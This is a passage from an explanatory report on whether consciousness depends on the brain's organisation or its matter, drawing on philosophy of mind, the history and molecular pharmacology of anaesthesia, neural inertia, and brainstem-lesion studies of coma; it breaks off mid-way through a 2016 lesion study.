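# Does consciousness depend on the brain's organisation or on its matter?

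## What is being asked, and how evidence could bear on it

Consciousness here means having any experience at all, such as seeing red, feeling an ache or dreaming. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that an organism is conscious if there is "something it is like" to be that organism. Being a bat probably feels like something, while being a stone probably doesn't.

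Most researchers agree that human consciousness depends on the brain, but they disagree about which features of the brain matter. Consciousness might depend on the brain's organisation, meaning how its cells connect and act on one another. Or it might depend on the material that has this organisation, which philosophers call the substrate. In that case, a silicon system with the same organisation might not be conscious. Anaesthetists, neurologists and philosophers have all worked on the problem, often separately, and their evidence does not all bear on the same claim.

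General anaesthesia is the simplest case. It is a reversible loss of consciousness that, according to *Windows to Consciousness*, more than 300 million patients undergo each year. Ten minutes after the injection, a patient's brain weighs almost the same as it did just before, and the same cells sit in the same places with the same connections between them. The only new material is a fraction of a gram of drug. But the patient, who was conscious before the injection, now has no experience of any kind, if all has gone as intended. In an excerpt published as TED's *Where does consciousness come from?* (2021), Seth says of his own anaesthesia, "I was simply not there." He says it could have lasted five minutes or fifty years, whereas deep sleep leaves some impression that time has passed.

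The loss, then, was not a loss of brain tissue. More argument is needed to show that consciousness depends only on the brain's organisation and not on its matter, because that conclusion conflates three claims.

### Three claims

The weakest claim is that the amount of matter does not settle whether a brain is conscious. The anaesthetised patient is enough to show this if the patient really is unconscious, but that assumption needs some care.

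A stronger claim, the *necessity claim*, is that consciousness needs a particular organisation. If this is true, breaking up that organisation stops experience, however much healthy tissue remains.

The *sufficiency claim*, which is stronger still, is that the right organisation would be enough for consciousness in any material. If so, a system of silicon chips organised like a human brain would be conscious. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defends a precise version, which he calls organisational invariance. Computational functionalism, a related view, adds that the relevant organisation is computational, so performing the right computations is enough.

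Someone can accept the necessity claim and reject the sufficiency claim without any inconsistency, and quite a few people do.

### What "matter itself" could mean

The rival idea, that consciousness depends on matter itself, also has several versions. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a survey from a group centred on Google DeepMind, covers most of them.

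On one reading, called panpsychism, the basic constituents of all matter have some rudimentary form of experience. On another, only a special physical process has experience. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff propose the collapse of quantum states in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside neurons, while Johnjoe McFadden proposes the electromagnetic field that the brain generates. On the third reading, called biological naturalism, only living tissue can have experience, though some of its defenders would accept something sufficiently like living tissue.

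All of these views give organisation a role. Panpsychists do not think that a rock has a rich inner life. As Chandaria and colleagues point out, they need the tiny experiences to be "appropriately organised" before anything like a human mind results, so they too must explain which organisation is right. Penrose and Hameroff propose that brain processes "orchestrate" the quantum states. So nearly everyone accepts some form of the necessity claim.

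Panpsychism does not obviously conflict with the sufficiency claim. If all matter already has a little experience, so does silicon, and a panpsychist can hold that organisation determines the rest. The claim's real opponents think a silicon copy would lack some necessary ingredient, whether a physical process or life. But a theory built on quantum processes rules out only ordinary computers and, as Chandaria and colleagues observe, leaves room for a conscious quantum computer.

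### Which systems, and why any

Panpsychism appeals to people partly because it promises to explain why there is experience in the first place, which is a different question from the one this report asks. It is known as the Hard Problem. In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (2002) states it as the question why the neural basis of an experience is the basis of that experience rather than of another one, or of none. Even a complete and correct list of the brain states that go with being conscious would not answer it.

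Whether consciousness depends on the brain's organisation or its matter is a question about which physical properties go with experience. Chandaria and colleagues call identifying these properties the mapping problem, and argue that physicalists, panpsychists and many dualists can work on it together while disagreeing about why the mapping holds. Chalmers draws much the same line between the shape and the strength of the laws that connect brains with experience. The choice between organisation and matter concerns their shape, meaning which physical properties figure in them. Their strength is whether they are logically necessary, or contingent like the law of gravity.

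Setting the Hard Problem aside still requires assuming that there is a mapping and that investigators can find it. If experiences had no effects, as epiphenomenalists believe, they would leave no evidence for establishing the mapping. Chandaria and colleagues exclude such views from their framework for stated methodological reasons and do not claim to have refuted them.

### The brain's parts, and three senses of "organisation"

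A neuron is a cell that adds up its inputs until they reach a threshold and then sends an electrical pulse, a spike, along its output fibre. The fibre meets other cells at junctions called synapses, where the spike usually releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Some of them form the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. The thalamus, near the middle of the brain, exchanges signals with almost all of the cortex and relays most sensory signals. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord, controls breathing, and contains small groups of cells that keep the rest of the brain awake.

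The number of neurons in a brain region evidently does not determine how much the region contributes to consciousness. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet Tononi and Koch (2015) note in *Consciousness* that patients who lose nearly all of it walk unsteadily and slur their speech but do not complain that their consciousness has dimmed.

"Organisation" can mean at least three things here, and arguments in this area go wrong when it slides from one to another.

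*Anatomical organisation* is which cells there are and how they are wired together. Researchers now have an almost complete description of it for small animals. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes the recent wiring map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. Such a map is essentially a large matrix whose entry $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, with a plus or minus sign where the map distinguishes excitatory from inhibitory connections. Mineault notes that the map omits the strength of each synapse, the time a signal takes to cross it, and the electrical properties of the cells.

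*Dynamical organisation* is how the activity of the parts is related across space and time. Anaesthesia changes this activity but leaves the connections between the parts almost unchanged. A patient's brain therefore keeps "the same organisation" throughout an operation only in the anatomical sense.

*Functional organisation* is more abstract. Chalmers specifies it by the number of components, the possible states of each, the rules by which each component's next state depends on the inputs and the previous states of all the components, and the rules for the outputs. The specification leaves open what the components are. Two systems with the same functional organisation are functional isomorphs when they are in corresponding states. The states must correspond because a sleeping twin, in Chalmers's example, might well share his wiring and rules but does not share his experiences.

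Anyone who claims that organisation suffices for consciousness must also say how finely it has to be specified, and the less detail they require, the stronger their claim. Chalmers requires enough detail to fix everything the system is disposed to do. He thinks the level of single neurons is probably fine enough for a brain, though a coarser one might also do. Block discusses a much looser copy, the "superficial functional isomorph", which matches a human being only in the causal relations that common sense recognises among mental states, inputs and outputs.

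Some people think consciousness depends on organisation but deny that running the right program is enough. Tononi and Koch, for example, hold that consciousness belongs to physical systems with certain causal properties. On their theory, a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience "next to nothing", because the hardware's causal structure is what matters. So whether the right organisation is enough can depend on whether "organisation" means the organisation of a program or of a physical machine.

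### Two kinds of test

To separate the effects of the brain's organisation from those of its matter, an experimenter can either disrupt the organisation and keep the matter, or replace the matter and keep the organisation.

Anaesthetists disrupt the brain's dynamics every day, using drugs that take effect within a minute or so and whose effects reverse. Surgical cuts and injuries disrupt its anatomy by severing fibres or destroying a small cluster of cells, while most of the brain stays as it was. In either case, researchers can compare the same brain before and after the disruption, which is about as good a control as biology offers.

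Even so, the result needs careful interpretation, because consciousness also stops when the heart stops, and nobody concludes that consciousness consists in blood flow. Blood flow is an *enabling condition*, something that consciousness needs but that isn't part of consciousness itself. Tononi and Koch count the heartbeat as an enabling condition, along with activity in certain brainstem nuclei. Chalmers's standard definition of a neural correlate of consciousness, quoted in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, allows for enabling conditions by requiring a brain state to be sufficient for the experience only "under conditions C".

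*Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision* describes a thought experiment for distinguishing the conditions that enable consciousness from consciousness itself. In it, a technique precise enough to produce the final brain activity directly skips the events that normally lead up to it. If the experience is unchanged, the skipped events were only prerequisites. No such technique exists for most of the interesting candidates. This matters because the dispute is largely over whether the living machinery of the cell is an enabling condition, like the heartbeat, or part of what consciousness is.

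If researchers used disruption tests to find a form of dynamical organisation that is present whenever people are conscious and absent whenever they are not, that would be excellent evidence for the necessity claim, but it would not establish the sufficiency claim. When a steel bridge is taken apart and its girders are stacked on the bank, there is as much steel as before but no bridge, so the arrangement matters. This doesn't show that the same arrangement in cardboard would carry a lorry, or that only steel would work, since aluminium might too.

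Every disruption test so far has the same limitation, because each compares only brains made of living cells. Block distinguishes a role from whatever fills it. A pill is sleep-inducing if it contains something that causes sleep, and a barbiturate is one thing that can fill that role. In a human brain, the functional roles and the biological mechanisms that fill them always occur together. As Chandaria and colleagues summarise Block's more recent work, we therefore do not know whether consciousness depends on the roles, the mechanisms, or both. A drug that disturbs the brain's large-scale coordination also alters the behaviour of particular proteins in particular cells, so someone who believes consciousness depends on a special physical process can say that the drug stopped that process.

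To separate the effects of organisation and matter, somebody would have to keep the brain's organisation and change its material. Nobody has done this for a whole brain of any species. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Only an emulation could serve as this test, and even then a critic like Tononi or Koch would object that the computer running it has the wrong causal structure.

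The practical obstacles are large too. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as of late 2025 no one had recorded the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and it was unresolved which biological details a faithful copy must include. The fly models that circulated online in September 2026 fall far short of such a copy. One influential model that Mineault describes gives every neuron the same threshold and timing, and derives the strength of each connection from the wiring map by multiplying by a single constant, which its makers found by trial and error. The model reproduces some simple behaviour but is nowhere near a functional isomorph of a fly.

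### Reports, memory and behaviour

All of this assumes that experimenters can tell when someone is conscious. They have to judge from what people say, remember and do. Tononi and Koch call report the "gold standard" of the laboratory, then list cases where it fails. Sleepwalkers talk and move about, though it is doubtful that they experience anything. Dreamers have vivid experiences while lying still and silent. Infants cannot report at all.

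This difficulty arises in anaesthesia. *Foundations of Human Consciousness* distinguishes connected consciousness, in which experience follows what is happening in the surroundings, from disconnected consciousness, as in a dream, and from having no experience. A patient who does not respond could be in any of these three conditions. Asking the patient afterwards is of limited help because people forget what they experienced.

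Patients may forget being conscious under anaesthesia, but anaesthetists can test for it at the time. They inflate a cuff on the patient's upper arm before giving the muscle relaxant, so that the relaxant never reaches the hand, and then ask the patient to squeeze. *General Anesthesia* gives a rate of 5 per cent for connected consciousness just after insertion of the breathing tube, and a higher rate in younger patients. Chauhan and Khan (2026), in *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, cite a pooled analysis in which 393 of 1,131 apparently anaesthetised patients, or about 35 per cent, responded to command. The true rate is disputed. Even at the lower rate, some comparisons between "conscious" and "unconscious" brains actually compare responsive brains with unresponsive ones, and a patient who does not respond may still be dreaming.

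With brain recordings, researchers can also use these methods on people who cannot answer, but they first have to validate each measure on people who can.

Better methods can reduce this problem for disruption tests, but it is much worse for replacement tests. In the TED excerpt, Seth imagines offering to replace your brain with a machine that is its equal in every way, with no guarantee that you will experience anything afterwards. The new you would say it was conscious whether or not it was, because the machine was specified to produce identical behaviour. A perfect functional isomorph must pass every behavioural test that the original passes, so passing cannot show whether the change of material made a difference. Chalmers, who believes the sufficiency claim, accepts that experimental evidence is notoriously hard to collect here and that conclusive proof is generally unavailable. He argues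 for the claim with thought experiments instead.

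## From 1846: How anaesthetics were traced from fats to particular proteins

On 16 October 1846, in the surgical amphitheatre of Massachusetts General Hospital, the dentist William Morton asked a patient, Gilbert Abbott, to breathe through a glass inhaler that held an ether-soaked sponge. Within minutes Abbott lay motionless, and the surgeon John Collins Warren removed a tumour from his neck. According to Harvard Medicine Magazine's *What Happens to the Brain Under Anesthesia*, this was the first public demonstration of ether as a surgical anaesthetic. Abbott reported afterwards that he had felt no pain, but nobody present could have told whether he had experienced nothing at all.

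Researchers soon found that ether and chloroform act on other organisms as well as people. In October 1848 Marcet, a professor in Geneva, described putting a drop or two of chloroform on a leaf stalk of the sensitive plant, whose leaflets fold up when touched. *On the Action of Chloroform on the Sensitive Plant (Mimosa Pudica)* reports that the leaflets closed pair by pair and, after reopening, hardly responded to touch, generally for some hours. An 1877 notice, *Sending Plants to Sleep*, described Paris experiments in which ether stopped cress seeds from germinating and made brewer's yeast dormant. Both recovered once the ether was gone. The French physiologist Claude Bernard published his plant experiments in 1878 and drew a sweeping conclusion, which Kelz and Mashour (2019) translate in *The Biology of General Anesthesia from Paramecium to Primate* as "what is alive must sense and can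 be anesthetized, the rest is dead."

Bernard was roughly right about the breadth of the effect. Kelz and Mashour report that the vapours disrupt some function in organisms from bacteria to people, all within about a tenfold range of concentration. In the Venus flytrap, for example, touching a trigger hair normally raises the calcium level in cells at the base of the hair, and an electrical pulse then spreads across the trap and shuts it. Pavlovič (2024) explains in *Touch, light, wounding* that under ether the cells at the base still respond, but the signal never leaves the hair, so the trap stays open even when insects walk on it.

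Some biologists have taken this as a sign that plants are conscious, since anaesthetics remove consciousness in people. *Anesthetics and plants* rejects this in its subtitle, "no pain, no brain, and therefore no consciousness". The inference is bad even if we can't be certain that plants lack experience. Ether affects cells in many ways, and loss of consciousness is one result in creatures that are conscious. The same caution applies to every molecule discussed below. If an anaesthetic binds to part of a neuron, it doesn't follow that consciousness depends on that part, because the same drug also disables yeast.

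### The oil rule

Around 1900 Hans Horst Meyer and Charles Ernest Overton independently found a striking regularity: the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, the less of it an animal needs. For an inhaled drug the rule amounts to

$$C \times \lambda \approx \text{constant},$$

where $C$ is the concentration in the inhaled gas that anaesthetises and $\lambda$ is the ratio of the drug's concentration in oil to its concentration in the gas above the oil. A drug twice as soluble needs half the concentration. So whatever the drug, anaesthesia sets in when about the same amount has dissolved in the oil. According to Kelz and Mashour, the correlation holds over six orders of magnitude of potency.

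Oil seemed to stand in for the fatty membrane that surrounds every cell. Ether, chloroform and the alcohols have no shape in common, so it was hard to imagine them all fitting the same receptor. Their effects also add up, so that half a dose of one inhaled drug and half a dose of another generally equal a full dose of either. *General anesthetics cause mitochondrial dysfunction and reduction of intracellular ATP levels* recounts that this encouraged the idea of a single site for all of them. The natural hypothesis was that the drug dissolves in the membrane, swells or loosens it, and so disrupts its function.

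This was the leading theory for most of the twentieth century. It attributed anaesthesia to a change in the brain's fat as a whole rather than in any particular component, which is perhaps the closest pharmacology has come to treating consciousness as dependent on the brain's matter. But a loosened membrane would have stopped consciousness by stopping neurons from signalling properly, so the theory never really treated matter and organisation as competing explanations.

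The theory that anaesthetics work by dissolving in fats also fitted the evidence poorly. Anaesthetics do expand membranes and disorder their fats, but *The Molecular Mechanisms of Anesthetic Action* points out that experimenters saw this mostly at concentrations far above those in patients. Some compounds resemble the volatile anaesthetics in structure and dissolve in fat just as well, yet have no significant anaesthetic effect. And when chemists lengthen the molecules in a family such as the alcohols, potency rises at first and then disappears rather suddenly, and solubility in oil doesn't explain why one more carbon atom should make that difference.

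### A protein from a firefly

Nicholas Franks and Bill Lieb showed in 1984 that the oil rule doesn't require any fat. They tested it on luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. Luciferase is a soluble protein, so they could purify it until no membrane remained. Its activity is easy to track because it gives off light when it acts on a smaller molecule called luciferin.

They added anaesthetics and found the concentration of each that halved the enzyme's activity. In *Do general anaesthetics act by competitive binding to specific receptors?* (1984) they reported that these concentrations were essentially identical to the ones that anaesthetise animals, over a 100,000-fold range of potency. The match held for halothane, chloroform, alcohols, ketones, ethers and alkanes. They also found that the drugs inhibit the enzyme by competing with luciferin for a binding site on the protein,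 and the site has room for one large anaesthetic molecule or more than one small one.

A greasy pocket in a protein therefore favours oil-soluble molecules much as a membrane does, so the Meyer-Overton correlation is consistent with either site. A pocket also has a limited size, which would explain why potency disappears in the longer members of a chemical family. Luciferase inhibition shows similar cutoffs.

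Luciferase plays no part in human consciousness, so Franks and Lieb's work showed only that anaesthetics could act by binding to a protein. They also noted that most proteins are insensitive to anaesthetics at these concentrations. Their result led researchers to look for proteins in the brain with similar pockets.

Mirror-image molecules provided a more direct test. Isoflurane comes in two forms that have the same atoms and bonds but differ like left and right gloves. Both dissolve equally well in oil, so the simple fat theory predicts that they are equally potent. A protein pocket is itself left- or right-handed, so it can hold one form better than the other. *Are volatile anesthetics neuroprotective or neurotoxic?* lists the unequal potency of such pairs among the findings that undermined the Meyer-Overton theory. According to *Inhaled Anesthetics*, one form of isoflurane and of several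 related drugs acts more strongly on two kinds of receptor in the brain, but the difference is smaller in whole animals than in isolated preparations.

Ten years after the firefly experiment, Franks and Lieb (1994) wrote in *Molecular and cellular mechanisms of general anaesthesia* that anaesthetics act "directly on proteins rather than on lipids". They thought the best candidates were channels that inhibit neurons.

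### One changed amino acid

The most important of these channels is the GABA-A receptor. GABA is the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, or signalling chemical. The receptor consists of five protein subunits around a pore. When GABA binds to the receptor, the pore opens and, in most adult neurons, chloride ions flow in. Their negative charge keeps the cell's voltage further from the threshold for a spike.

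Propofol, the drug most often used to start general anaesthesia today, binds to a different part of the same receptor and makes the pore close more slowly. Each release of GABA therefore lets in more chloride and keeps the receiving cell quiet for longer. The drug works mostly by strengthening a signal the brain is already sending.

A drug can bind to a receptor without that binding causing anaesthesia, so geneticists tested the link by altering the receptor in mice. In the mutation N265M, methionine (M) replaces asparagine (N) at position 265 of the β3 subunit, a chain of several hundred amino acids. The mice still have their β3 receptors, and their membranes contain the same fats, so the mutation should make no difference if anaesthetics work by loosening membranes in general.

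The mutation made a large difference for some drugs. *β3-containing gamma-aminobutyric acidA receptors are not major targets*, by Liao, Sonner and colleagues, summarises earlier findings that the mutant mice resist various effects of propofol and of etomidate, another injected anaesthetic. But the mice needed only 16 per cent more enflurane and 21 per cent more halothane than ordinary mice before they stopped pulling a limb away from a painful stimulus. So the receptor accounts for much of the effect of the two injected drugs but rather little of the effect of the inhaled ones.

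The mutations also showed that different receptors account for different components of anaesthesia. According to *Isoflurane Potentiation of GABAA Receptors Is Reduced but Not Eliminated*, receptors containing β2 subunits account for the sedation caused by etomidate and propofol, while those containing β3 account for slowed breathing, immobility and the loss of the righting reflex, by which a mouse laid on its back turns itself over. The effect on memory depends on something else. In *Mapping the contribution of β3-containing GABAA receptors*, researchers tested whether mice under propofol could learn to avoid a place, and found that the drug blocked memory in the β3 mutants too.

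This makes it harder to use the mice as evidence about consciousness. Researchers use the righting reflex as the standard stand-in for consciousness, but a mouse that has lost the reflex can't report whether it is dreaming. The mutation shows beyond reasonable doubt that a particular protein mediates certain effects of propofol on behaviour. It is plausible, but less certain, that the same protein mediates the loss of experience.

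### Other drugs and unsettled targets

Ketamine acts mainly by blocking the NMDA receptor, a channel that responds to glutamate, the brain's chief excitatory transmitter. It therefore reduces excitation, whereas propofol increases inhibition. Researchers have imaged human NMDA receptors with ketamine bound to them, and Pavlovič describes two amino acids that hold the drug in place. The related plant proteins lack both, which may explain why a Venus flytrap can still close under ketamine.

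Xenon blocks NMDA receptors too, though it is an inert gas whose single atoms form almost no chemical bonds. It can still settle in a greasy pocket, held by weak attractions. *Developments in the Study of Inert Gas Biological Effects* reviews work on how such gases affect a range of channels, pumps and receptors. (Claims that different isotopes of xenon have different potencies belong to the debate over quantum theories of consciousness.)

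Four decades of research on the vapours have found many mechanisms that contribute to their effect, but none that explains it alone. Kelz and Mashour review the candidates. Mice without TREK-1, a channel that lets potassium leak out of neurons, resist five volatile anaesthetics. In worms, mutations that increase neurotransmitter release generally produce resistance, and those that reduce it produce extra sensitivity. Anaesthetics also bind to the microtubules inside cells. No single mutation in any species abolishes the response to the vapours.

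Mitochondria supply cells with energy, partly through a component called complex I. Worms with a defect in complex I can be anaesthetised with doses of several ethers that are 25 to 80 per cent lower than normal. People with complex I disorders are also unusually sensitive to volatile anaesthetics, whereas patients with other defects in the same energy-producing chain are not. Perhaps anaesthetics work partly by depriving synapses of energy. The energy supply would then naturally be classed with blood flow as a condition that enables consciousness, though someone who thinks metabolism is part of consciousness would describe the same finding differently.

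Some experiments have also partly revived the idea that anaesthetics act on fat. Membranes contain small, well-ordered patches of fat, and Pavlovič describes experiments suggesting that anaesthetics break up these patches, releasing an enzyme that activates TREK-1. If this is right, the drug acts first on a particular arrangement of fat, but the effect still ends at a particular protein.

Opinions differ on how much of this remains unknown. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics*, a 2025 review, says it is unclear which molecular targets matter most in clinical anaesthesia. The anaesthetist Emery Brown, interviewed by Harvard Medicine Magazine in June 2026, thinks the field now understands the main mechanisms. These views may conflict less than they seem to, since one can understand what a drug does to the brain's circuits without knowing every molecule through which it acts. Kelz and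 Mashour observe that in animals with nervous systems, nearly all the known targets would affect synapses, by changing how much transmitter a neuron releases or how its neighbour responds. This convergence is decent evidence that anaesthetics end consciousness by disturbing communication between cells, but it isn't conclusive, because the drugs also disturb the inside of the cells.

### How small is the disturbance?

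People who argue that consciousness depends on organisation often stress how little anaesthetic it takes to remove it. A rough calculation shows how far this is true.

Suppose the brain of a patient under propofol contains 4 micrograms of the drug per gram of tissue, close to the concentrations anaesthetists aim for in blood. A 1,400 g brain would then hold 5.6 mg, or 4 parts per million by mass. Infusion pumps estimate the concentration in the brain from a mathematical model, and until recently hardly anyone had checked these estimates against human tissue.

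Van Hese, Theys and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of predicted and real propofol and remifentanil concentrations*, did check it, using tissue that surgeons had to remove from patients with epilepsy. In the five patients whose tissue they tested for propofol, the pump predicted between 3.7 and 4.5 micrograms per millilitre. The tissue actually contained between 5.64 and 7.68 micrograms per gram, with a median of 7.11. Using the median instead of the assumed 4, the same brain holds

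$$7.11\ \mu\text{g/g} \times 1{,}400\ \text{g} \approx 10\ \text{mg},$$

or about 7 parts per million. Five patients with one sample each is not much to go on. A larger study, Kawata, Yonezawa and colleagues (2024), in *Development of extended pharmacokinetic models for propofol*, used 112 brain samples from 57 patients and estimated that at steady state the brain holds about 1.3 to 1.4 times the concentration in plasma. With the usual 3 to 4 micrograms per millilitre of plasma, this gives between 5 and 8 mg for the whole brain. The true figure probably lies somewhere around there or a little higher, and in any case it is well under a thousandth of one per cent of the brain's mass.

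The number of molecules gives quite another impression. One mole of propofol weighs 178 g, so 10 mg contains

$$\frac{0.010\ \text{g}}{178\ \text{g/mol}} \times 6.02 \times 10^{23}\ \text{mol}^{-1} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{19}$$

molecules. Divided among 86 billion neurons, this is about 390 million each (the assumed 4 micrograms gives about 220 million). Even if every neuron had 10,000 synapses, there would be some 39,000 molecules for each synapse.

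These shares overstate how much of the drug can act on receptors. Other cells and the blood vessels hold some of it, and much of the rest is in fat or bound to proteins that have no part in anaesthesia. *Effects of ketamine and propofol on muscarinic plateau potentials* puts the free concentration in plasma at about 0.5 micromolar during ordinary surgery. If the fluid around neurons has a similar concentration, each cubic micrometre of it, roughly the volume of a small synapse, contains about 300 free molecules. So the drug reaches practically every synapse, but it acts directly only where there are suitable receptors.

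The mass of propofol is small, but calling the intervention a "small disturbance" is misleading because the drug alters billions of junctions at the same time. Its effect therefore doesn't show that a slight disturbance is enough to end consciousness.

In rodents, a slighter intervention can produce general anaesthesia. Kelz and Mashour describe experiments in which researchers injected anaesthetics that act on GABA receptors into a cluster of only several thousand neurons in the brainstem, and the whole animal went under general anaesthesia. The cluster belongs to the system that controls waking, however, so the obvious reading is that the injection works like a switch, which can be small even when it controls something large.

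### Going under and waking up

Responsiveness falls off steeply as the dose rises. Friedman, Sun and colleagues (2010), in *A Conserved Behavioral State Barrier Impedes Transitions between Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness and Wakefulness*, exposed mice and fruit flies to rising and then falling concentrations of two vapours. They counted a mouse as anaesthetised when it lost its righting reflex, and a fly when it stopped moving for at least five minutes. To each set of results they fitted a curve of the form

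$$\text{fraction anaesthetised} = \frac{1}{1 + (EC_{50}/C)^{h}},$$

where $C$ is the concentration, $EC_{50}$ is the concentration at which half the animals are anaesthetised, and $h$, the Hill slope, measures how steep the curve is.

| Animal and drug | $EC_{50}$ going under (% of an atmosphere) | $EC_{50}$ waking (% of an atmosphere) | $h$ going under | $h$ waking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, halothane | 0.77 | 0.27 | 30.9 | 3.7 |
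| Mouse, isoflurane | 0.90 | 0.83 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| Fly, halothane | 0.52 | 0.22 | 11.8 | 3.4 |
| Fly, isoflurane | 0.43 | 0.29 | 9.0 | 5.1 |

By this formula, the concentration must rise by a factor of $81^{1/h}$ to take a population from 10 per cent anaesthetised to 90 per cent. For mice entering halothane anaesthesia the factor is 1.15, so 15 per cent more vapour takes a group from mostly upright to mostly unresponsive.

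The curve is a count of animals, each of which either rights itself or doesn't, so its steepness shows that the animals have very similar thresholds. It doesn't show how abruptly any one of them loses consciousness. The threshold also depends on which response is tested. With propofol alone, people stop responding to speech at about 5.4 micrograms per millilitre of plasma and to pain only at about 27, according to *Effects of ketamine and propofol on muscarinic plateau potentials*.

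The gap between going under and waking is the more surprising result. Half the mice lost their righting reflex at 0.77 per cent halothane, but the concentration had to fall to 0.27 per cent before half had regained it. Drug lingering in the brain after its concentration in the air falls does not explain the gap. Friedman and colleagues measured the vapours in the mice's brains and found less at the waking threshold than at the threshold for going under. They call the brain's resistance to changing state *neural inertia*.

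Mutations change the gap between the concentration at which animals go under and the lower one at which they wake. Mice that can't make noradrenaline, a transmitter that promotes wakefulness, went under with isoflurane at 0.77 per cent, close to the 0.87 per cent for their normal siblings, but woke at 0.37 per cent instead of 0.75. When the experimenters restored noradrenaline in the brain and spinal cord alone, both thresholds returned almost to normal. In flies, a potassium-channel mutation that shortens sleep nearly closed the gap, with thresholds of 0.49 and 0.47 per cent.

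If this is right, the amount of drug does not by itself determine an animal's state. Friedman and colleagues point out that a mouse breathing 0.4 per cent halothane may be awake or anaesthetised, depending on which it was before. Two such mice have the same kinds of cells and breathe the same vapour, but their brains have been doing different things. This fits the idea that the state depends on dynamical organisation rather better than it fits any account based on what the brain is made of. The two brains presumably also differ chemically, for instance in how much noradrenaline their neurons are releasing, but that difference is itself part of the brain's activity.

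It is much less clear whether people show neural inertia, mainly because nobody can sample a healthy volunteer's brain as they lose consciousness and wake. Luppi, Spindler and colleagues (2021) review the conflicting results in *The Inert Brain*. Sepulveda and colleagues found that volunteers lost responsiveness at higher propofol concentrations than those at which they regained it, but acknowledged that the drug might not have reached equilibrium between blood and brain. Another team found no inertia with propofol but did find some with sevoflurane, an inhaled drug, when patients also received an opioid. A third team found inertia with both drugs in the slow waves of the EEG, the electrical recording from the scalp. Critics replied that the effect disappears under a different assumption about how quickly the drug enters and leaves the brain.

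If a drug moves between blood and brain more slowly than the model assumes, the model will overestimate how much is in the brain when a person loses consciousness and underestimate how much remains when they wake, which looks exactly like inertia. The tissue measurements by Kawata and colleagues suggest that propofol may move slowly. Their exchange rate of 0.014 per minute implies a half-time of about 50 minutes, whereas the rates in the standard models imply less than three minutes. This doesn't refute human inertia, because a piece of tissue includes drug dissolved in fat, far from any receptor, and the concentration at the receptors may change much faster. Luppi and colleagues cite a modelling study which showed that the usual experiments cannot distinguish real inertia from a wrong assumption about how fast the drug moves.

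They still think inertia is likely in humans because it is widespread among animals. They suggest that many anaesthetics may induce a kind of artificial sleep. People are groggy after sleep, and a groggy brain, like a sleepy one, needs less drug to stay unconscious. This would explain why sleep-deprived animals show more inertia, and why halothane, which doesn't relieve the need for deep sleep in rodents, produces more inertia than isoflurane, which does. Ketamine anaesthesia barely resembles sleep, so they expect it to produce hardly any inertia, but they knew of no experiment that had tested this.

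## From 1917: Which brain injuries end consciousness and which do not

An anaesthetic reaches nearly every part of the brain at once, so it's hard to tell from anaesthesia which parts are necessary for consciousness. Injuries are local, and for more than a century neurologists have compared those that leave a patient unresponsive with those that don't. They have found that the amount of tissue lost is a poor predictor of whether a patient will be unresponsive.

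In 1917 the Viennese neurologist Constantin von Economo described encephalitis lethargica, an illness then spreading through Europe. After a fever, some patients slept for weeks or months, although a doctor could usually rouse them. Others could barely sleep. Von Economo examined the brains of many who had died and found damage towards the back of the hypothalamus, a small structure just below the thalamus, in the sleepy patients and towards its front in the sleepless ones. According to *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* (Grady, Boes and Geerling, 2022), the hypothalamus was the first part of the brain that anyone linked to wakefulness.

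Later researchers reproduced the sleepiness in rats with knife cuts and in monkeys with large electrical burns. But a toxin that kills cell bodies and spares passing fibres made animals sleepy only for a while. The illness had therefore probably killed local cells in von Economo's patients and also broken fibres on their way up from the brainstem.

### From the hypothalamus down to the pons

In the 1930s the Belgian physiologist Frédéric Bremer cut through the brainstems of cats at different heights and recorded the EEG. After a cut through the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, the cortex produced large slow waves like those of sleep. After a cut between the brainstem and the spinal cord, the EEG still alternated between sleeping and waking patterns. Bremer concluded that the brain stays awake because sensory signals keep reaching it, and that the higher cut had blocked too many of them.

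In 1949, Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun showed that stimulating the core of a cat's brainstem with electrical pulses changed the EEG to the pattern of an alert animal. Destroying the central part of the midbrain abolished the effect, but destroying the surrounding parts, where the main sensory pathways run, did not. They inferred that there was a route to the cortex separate from these pathways, which became known as the ascending reticular activating system.

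Their method was crude. Grady and colleagues point out that the pulses came 50 to 300 times a second, far faster than most brainstem neurons fire. Waking an animal by stimulating a region also doesn't show that wakefulness depends on that region, since stimulating a nerve outside the brain can wake the animal too. To show that it does, an experimenter has to destroy or silence the region.

Experimenters therefore went on cutting, and found that a difference of a few millimetres in where they cut a cat's brainstem could determine whether its EEG was normal or comatose. A Japanese group started from the case of a patient who became comatose after a surgeon's exploratory puncture of the brainstem. They pushed glass rods into the brainstems of awake cats and monkeys, and the animals quickly fell into a coma when a rod damaged one side of the upper pons, the part of the brainstem just below the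 midbrain.

### Two cubic millimetres

The best-known human evidence comes from Fischer, Boes and colleagues (2016), in *A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions*. They compared 12 patients whose brainstem injuries had caused coma with 24 whose brainstem injuries had not. They mapped every injury onto a standard brain and tested at each point whether damage was more common in the comatose patients. Only a small region of about 2 cubic millimetres, towards the back of the upper pons, stood out. The injury included this region in 10 of the 12 comatose patients and 1 of the 24 others, according to Technology Networks' *Insight into the seat of human consciousness*, a reprint of the hospital's press release.

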